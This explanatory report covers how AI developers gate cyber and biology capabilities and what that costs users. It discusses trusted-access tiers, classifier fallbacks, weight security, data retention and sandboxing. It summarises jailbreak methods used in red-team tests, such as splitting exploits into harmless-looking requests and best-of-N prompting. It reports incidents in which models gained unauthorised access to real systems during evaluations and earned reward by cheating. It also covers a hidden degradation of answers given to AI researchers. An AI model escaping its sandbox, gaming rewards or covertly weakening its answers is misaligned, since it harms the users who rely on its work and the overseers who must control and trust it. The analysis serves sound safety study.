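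A credential has to predict how someone will use an answer, and a person's identity is only a partial guide to that. A verified engineer can still attack another company's server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) names three things the company needs to know with more confidence: who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised.

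### Who gets access, and to what

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. By May it had three levels of access, and OpenAI published examples of how each handled the same work. When asked to demonstrate a published flaw so that a team could test its fix, the default model refused or offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the working demonstration but refused to run it against a live website. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would do both.

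In August OpenAI split Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence programme, into two branches. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), Blue is for general defence and Red is for authorised security research with more advanced models.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened Claude Mythos, the company's most cyber-capable family of models, to organisations that secure critical software. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the two would merge into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's generally available models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, block most cyber work. The tier details below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions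 for verified defenders* (2026).

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, testing repairs | Stealing credentials, deploying malware, exploiting other people's systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | A limited number of approved customers | Specialised models for authorised attack testing | Work outside the agreed scope |
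| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | In-house and government attack-testing teams, security testing firms | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
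| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | The fewest cyber blocks of any tier | Use outside authorised testing |

Anthropic tested the effect of the access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access isn't meant to cover multistage operations like these, so the 46 blocks don't measure a false-positive rate.

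The hospital engineer's request looks like a case for Defense Access, since she wants to confirm a flaw in a system her employer owns. Anthropic aims to answer such applications within a few days, which is fast for vetting but still a long wait for someone with an exposed server. Both this programme and OpenAI's are for security work, so neither would help the virologists whose questions a biology filter blocks.

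On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, on most cyber tasks, "even when Astra does not refuse the request". In May, OpenAI had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than the ordinary model but not significantly more capable. Privileged users can now get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals, so someone who steals an account could do more damage. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

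A week later, OpenAI released Daybreak Red Team, an early-access tool whose agents look for flaws in a customer's application and test the repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that the agents run in isolated environments and that a review system controls which applications they can reach. This limits what the agents can attack, regardless of who is logged in. The degree of protection depends on how well OpenAI checks that customers have the right to test the applications they name.

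A developer could also build such tiers with the removable modules that Roland and colleagues designed. If the developer turned off the relevant module for unverified users, a jailbreak would give them access to much less than bypassing a filter would.

### Misused accounts and the need for monitoring

An attacker who can't pass verification may steal a verified user's account. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on login protection that resists phishing. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system has this protection. The requirement makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop an employee from misusing a genuine one.

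Even one such account can matter, because the blocking rule depends on the share of requests that are harmful, not the share of users. Suppose 10,000 verified users each send ten exploit requests in a month, and a thief sends 1,000 from one stolen account. About 1% of the requests are harmful, ten times the 0.1% threshold, although only one account was stolen. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring users after verifying them.

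Verified users give up some privacy under that monitoring. Anthropic requires them to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. The October programme makes an exception for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 under such an arrangement. Anthropic has also said that eligible companies will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control, which would suit a hospital better. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers keep their usage out of model training, but this does not by itself keep it out of a misuse review.

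### Small teams, foreign researchers and incumbents

Verification is easiest for organisations that already have a reputation. Individual researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and they need a record of reporting vulnerabilities to get Defense Access. But a newcomer may need the better tools to build that record. Users on Anthropic's free plan are also ineligible, according to its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

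OpenAI's main way of helping organisations with little money is to subsidise their access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Exame reports that the subsidised access lasts six months. Applicants still have to pass the vetting.

Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier together with the US government, which gives foreign defenders a further reason to worry. A researcher in a country on poor terms with the United States may doubt that skill and honesty will be enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists users abroad: NATO, the EU's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. All of these are public bodies in or allied with the West, so the list does little to reassure an independent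 researcher elsewhere.

Trusted access may also favour established security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved vendors can build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell. A small hospital could benefit from these products without applying for access itself, which partly answers the complaint about small teams. But a start-up still waiting for approval would have to compete using a model that refuses much of the work. A published standard for approval, with deadlines and a right of appeal, would reduce the established companies' advantage.

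### Attackers who use open-weight models

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can avoid such limits by running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Defenders can run open-weight models too, and Hugging Face reports doing so to keep access to sensitive material. But as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* points out, a user who does this gives up the provider's filters and updates.

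The objection is correct for anything an open-weight model does equally well. Refusing the criminal then prevents almost nothing, so the developer should answer the engineer without asking for her credentials. The objection is weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have, because restricting access to them gives verified defenders a head start until open-weight models catch up.

The head start helps only if defenders use it to repair software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, a count from Anthropic and a limited number of its partners. Repairs are slower. Patch the Planet is a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source developers. When Exame checked its dashboard on 25 October, 1,316 of the 1,995 findings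 were still waiting for a patch, and the developers had accepted only 466 of the 679 patches already written. An attacker who finds one of the unrepaired flaws with an open-weight model can exploit it without joining any access programme.

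## Claude Fable 5: how one model's safeguards were set and revised

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model, with identical weights, under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5, so comparing the two shows what those safeguards take away. Over the next twelve weeks Anthropic revised the safeguards four times. Some revisions helped users by improving detection and some by loosening rules, and the published figures only partly separate the two effects.

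### What the launch version diverted

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, and a notice tells the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), software that connects through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on the fallback. A false positive might therefore give a chat user a slightly worse answer but stop another company's program from working.

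How much the fallback takes away depends on the task. The system card compares Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, to Opus 4.8.

| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Programs crashed by finding an unknown flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Programs where the flaw also gave some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |

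An engineer who wants to reproduce a published flaw loses little, because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at that. Someone building an exploit gets only about half as far with Opus 4.8. In practice both may lose more, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber restrictions.

The classifiers caught nearly all undisguised attempts at this kind of work. On the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Attackers who disguise their requests are harder to stop. Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

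Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry because Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers and the model's growing scientific ability. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to defend crops against an engineered disease, and two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three that had one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can sometimes make up for missing expertise.

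The safety margin in cybersecurity was also wider than for any earlier Anthropic model, and the company admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Its main defence, made in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology or hacking. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that are probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach dangerous ones.

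In July Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. Anthropic expected to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find, but it still blocked a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. The classifiers are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging and responding to a break-in.

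The hospital engineer's request for an exploit belongs to the high-risk group, so Anthropic wouldn't count diverting it as a false positive, even though she means no harm. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out part of what legitimate users lose.

### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that this figure covers every fallback, including those that stopped a real attack. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions that had a false alarm.

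The figure is also a share of sessions, which can contain one request or hundreds. If every session had 100 exchanges and fallbacks were independent, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean the safeguards diverted about one exchange in 2,000. With five exchanges per session, they would have diverted about one in 100.

Fallbacks also affected some users far more than others. A biologist would have seen one after most questions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics had triggered fallbacks. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so fallbacks on that work were errors by the company's own standard. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic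 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

### Hidden limits on AI research

The launch version also had a restriction that users couldn't see. If a request was about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, which estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

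If those organisations used the model as much as the average customer and accounted for all the affected traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. AI companies probably use it much more than average, which would lower that share.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. In a statement in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it said it hid the restriction because users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and have very few false positives. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Hiding the safeguard deprives users of feedback they could use to keep rewording a request until it gets through. If they can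 see each fallback, the developer has to block similar requests too.

But the secrecy had drawbacks that a false-positive rate doesn't measure. Without a fallback notice, users may unknowingly build on a weakened answer instead of complaining or switching models. A researcher comparing models could publish a wrong result. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% estimate or the claim of few false positives, and Anthropic would have received fewer reports of mistakes.

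Several critics also objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research and sabotaging anyone else who tried to use it that way, which would increase its power over the field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog review of the system card, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models but called the hidden weakening a serious mistake.

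Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It now sends flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 and tells users when it does, and API users get a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so it's unclear how much narrower the hidden version was.

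### The June suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, Fable 5's answers added almost no harm.

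This account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was the subject of the order. Officials may have had good reason to be more cautious on 12 June, because a method that gets the model to do one borderline task may also get it to do worse ones, and checking for that takes time. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

During that time it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often other attacks get through. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

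The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. By Anthropic's argument, the behaviour it blocks was hardly dangerous, so the stricter classifier prevented little direct harm. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If the classifier helped get the controls lifted, most users were better off with it, because they had been without the model for nearly three weeks.

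### The biology revision in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced that in its tests a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. People who ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology should get far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

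If people kept asking the same questions, the drop means that about 17 of every 20 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

The improvement in detection is harder to measure. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless biology from dual-use research, which would be a gain in technique. But at launch the company had wanted the classifier to stop almost all biology, so it was following a broad rule when it diverted a question about a blood test. A narrower rule would have reduced fallbacks even if the classifier had been no better at telling requests apart. Miss rates from before and after the change would help settle this, but Anthropic published none for biology. It wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

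Anthropic has also described the 85% fall in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* gave 85% as the fall in fallbacks for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. If only the second description is right, the total fell by less, because it also includes the dual-use requests that Anthropic still diverts.

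Little changed for virologists. To use the full model, they have to go through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled its first participants by September in partnership with the US government.

### Fable 5.1's looser rule and better detection

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic said its cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. In the same announcement, Anthropic said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because some interventions are correct.

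Customer complaints had given Anthropic a reason to act. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

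Part of the improvement comes from a looser rule that lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still diverts requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic treats compiled programs differently because attackers often lack the source code. Hospitals often lack the source code for software they buy too, so the new rule may not help the engineer find flaws in her server, and Fable 5.1 still won't write the exploit she needs to test her repair.

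The looser rule alone could account for much of the drop. Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times in a week, and 40 of those interventions stopped searches for flaws in source code. Permitting those searches would cut the number to 60, and better detection would have to remove only another 20 to reach the advertised 60% reduction. Anthropic hasn't published the actual split.

There is some evidence that detection improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers block far fewer purely defensive tasks, such as patching a known flaw, which the earlier rules were also meant to allow. But the looser rule probably helped too. Because the revised policy permits searching source code for flaws, ordinary patching is further from anything forbidden, so the safety margin covers less of it. Anthropic credits the revised policy with making the reduction possible.

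Anthropic published more about misses in cybersecurity than it had in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they flagged practically all of them. A harder test used an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts and go back to try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. Its tasks included ransomware and data theft, which both the old and the new rules forbid. On this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Users benefit from fewer false alarms without a visible loss of protection against serious attacks, although an internal test can't establish how either model would fare against the best human attackers.

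Outside testers found some weaknesses. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit alone, but in four sessions the testers obtained one by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing firm, got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

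Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure, because its policy now permits it. But identifying vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers' bypass achieved in June, and the government responded by restricting the model. Comparing misses between versions therefore requires a fixed definition of harm as well as a fixed set of attacks.

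Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic said at the launch that its Cyber Verification Program would soon include Mythos-class models, for security teams that need more access than the safeguards allow.

### Scoring a model that hands over to another

Fallbacks also make benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a tester has to decide what to do when Fable 5 passes a task to Opus 4.8. Let *f* be the share of tasks diverted, *s* the success rate of Fable 5 on the tasks it keeps, and *t* the success rate of Opus 4.8 on the others. There are three obvious ways to calculate the score:

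- Counting diverted tasks as failures gives (1 − *f*)*s*.
- Counting the answers from Opus 4.8 gives (1 − *f*)*s* + *ft*.
- Leaving out the diverted tasks gives *s*.

If the safeguards divert 10% of tasks to Opus 4.8, which solves 40% of them, and Fable 5 solves 60% of the rest, there are three possible scores. The score is 54% if diverted tasks count as failures, 58% if Opus 4.8's answers count, and 60% if diverted tasks are omitted. The 54% is right for a customer whose software gets refusals, and the 58% is right for someone using the app. The 60% measures Fable 5's ability on the tasks it may do, but it isn't comparable with another model's score on the whole test, because the omitted tasks may be unusually hard or easy.

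According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to tell which model had answered. Most testers used the API, where a flagged prompt got no answer unless they had enabled the fallback to Opus 4.8. Two careful testers could therefore get different scores for Fable 5 on the same tasks.

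Anthropic did not always score Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same way when safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, while an Opus model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent progress may come from that difference. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, both models got a zero for such tasks, so that comparison is fairer.

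The most direct estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test on which Anthropic published scores for both versions of the newer model. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%, about a twelfth lower. Some of that gap may be chance, since Anthropic's results on a related science test have a standard error of about four points. Even with its safeguards, Fable 5.1 outscored Opus 5, at 52.3%.

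## Security measures and their costs

Security measures can protect people without withholding anything from users, unlike the safeguards described so far, which withhold something such as an answer or an account. If Anthropic guards the weights of Fable 5 better, the hospital engineer gets the same answers as before, while the criminal loses a chance to copy the model and run it without its classifiers. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which has to buy hardware, pay engineers to install it and accept that its staff will work more slowly. Some measures also require keeping conversations that customers want deleted.

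### Protecting the weights from theft

Developers usually describe weight security on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can at best keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target.

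*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for level 5; no final standard exists yet. To defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, it proposes putting model development on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and containing only the systems that need direct access to the weights.

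Some of these measures take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A developer that wants this option has to pay for buildings and influence the design of future chips now, before it knows whether it will need them.

### A cap on outgoing data

Weights are very large files and text is small, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the enclave without getting in the way of ordinary answers. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody has noticed. If the file has *S* bytes, the cap is *C* bytes per second and ordinary traffic uses *U*, a thief who hides in the unused capacity needs

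*T* = *S* / (*C* − *U*) seconds.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the connection can carry 1.25 billion bytes per second. A thief using the whole connection could copy the weights in about 13 minutes. Now suppose the developer caps outgoing data at 100,000 bytes per second. If 200 researchers are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second and four bytes per token, their text uses 200 × 50 × 4 = 40,000 bytes per second. This is well under the cap, so their answers arrive as fast as before. The thief is left with 60,000 bytes per second and would need about 193 days to copy the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut this to 48 days, which still gives the developer weeks to notice.

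The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A public service writing a million answers at once at the same speed would need a cap of 200 million bytes per second. At that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the terabyte in 83 minutes. The draft standard is mainly for developers that use their best models for their own research, which produces much less traffic. Developers can also reduce the traffic, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

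A cap does not protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some training techniques in a brief conversation.

The cap also slows the developer's own transfers. Moving the weights to another building over the capped connection would take months, so staff would have to carry them on encrypted drives. Training one model across several buildings requires frequent exchanges of large updates, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may be infeasible under the cap, though they list it as an open question. For a company that has spread its chips over several sites, being unable to train across them could be a greater burden than paying for any of the equipment.

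### Two-person approval

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on the most capable models. For example, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new server submits a request, a second authorised person checks it, and the system makes the copy only after both have approved. A single bribed employee or stolen login is then not enough to copy the weights.

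Requiring a second person to approve requests takes up that person's time and makes engineers wait. If a team makes 30 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks take five hours of skilled work a day. A tired approver may start agreeing without reading the requests, which removes most of the protection but still delays the work. The developer can limit both problems by requiring approval only for the few operations that could expose the model's weights.

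Other rules in the draft would slow researchers in similar ways. They couldn't bring phones into the protected rooms or hold video calls there, and all code would have to pass testing and be digitally signed before it ran in an enclave. That last rule would probably be the hardest for researchers used to changing a line of code and rerunning an experiment within minutes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a partial figure for the staff time that security takes. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old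 work by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two months on this work, the total was about 25 years of engineering time. Product teams also stopped developing most new features, a loss to users that refusal counts would not measure.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

The second measure is data retention. Until June 2026, many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

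Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. A month of records makes the hundreds of failed attempts easy to find.

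By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open those that an automated system had flagged, and each access went into a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law required the company to keep it.

Those protections didn't satisfy many businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) notes that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had negotiated, and that they could opt out only by using a weaker model. Regulated companies had particular trouble. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another firm hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Rules on privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports can also restrict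 who may read them, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to.

Anthropic had written that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that this could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

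### Letting the customer hold the data

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Each customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Software scans them for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer's security team receives an alert and decides what to do. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations that triggered it.

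Anthropic released a public beta of the system on 23 November, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft's Foundry, which was also part of Anthropic's September plan, was still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

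Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed this arrangement in late November, by then also for Fable 5.2, the newest version. Real-time filters stayed on, but monitoring over the 30-day window did not cover these customers. Anthropic had said in June that it needed this monitoring for models of this strength, so it accepted some loss of protection to keep these customers.

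Storage should cost very little. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and it expects the customer's storage fees to be "immaterial", though it gives no amount. A rough calculation supports this. An exchange of 20,000 tokens takes up about 80,000 bytes, so a company with 100,000 such exchanges a day would keep about 240 gigabytes at any time. If its cloud provider charged 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, the bill would be $6 a month, plus fees for reading and writing the data. Investigating the alerts will probably cost far more, because it takes security staff's time, and the total depends on how many alerts are false.

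The new design gives up some protection in exchange for privacy. If thieves use a law firm's stolen login, the firm has a strong reason to act on the alert. But if the customer is a front for the attackers, the alert goes to them, and Anthropic has to decide, without reading what they wrote, whether to close the account. The design's protection therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts as eligible.

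One purpose of the June rule was to help Anthropic find and reduce false positives. Help Net Security reports that data held under the new system will not be used to train classifiers. If the harmless requests of banks and hospitals differ from everyone else's, the classifiers may therefore keep blocking those requests for longer.

### Isolating training and test environments

The third measure limits what a model can reach while its developer trains or tests it. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic tightened its own after reporting on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations.

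OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and has arranged its networks so that a break-in at one job or service should not be enough to reach the internet. Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must check their sandbox before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens.

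The two companies stopped work to install these controls. OpenAI paused every frontier-model job in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. The table shows the main stoppages the companies reported between August and October.

| Company | Work that stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
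| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Astra jobs that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August; many still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | No length given; over by 31 August |
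| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks"; some still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the 28 August date and adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the 11-day pause followed a separate incident in September, in which a research model gained limited internet access.

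These durations don't directly measure how much research was lost. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work, so some of the computing power probably went to other uses. Suppose the paused jobs normally used 30% of the company's research computing and half of that found another use. A two-week pause would then waste about two days' worth of research computing. Research could be set back by more than two days, because a delayed run also holds up every project that needs its result.

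OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the costs and delays it reported in August. The only one comes from outside experts, who told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes salaries, the new sandboxes and delayed work. On 1 September, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) only that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference computing it covers, which is more precise than anything either company has published about the cost of isolation.

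Some of the controls also affect customers, although security measures generally don't require refusing their requests. OpenAI extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to customers' use of Astra. If the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. In software that uses the API, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor could interrupt harmless work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time, but gave no false-positive rate.

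Some stoppages also have benefits that partly offset their drawbacks. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, mainly because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks where the model could earn its reward by cheating. Fixing a broken task probably makes the model trained on it more useful as well as safer.

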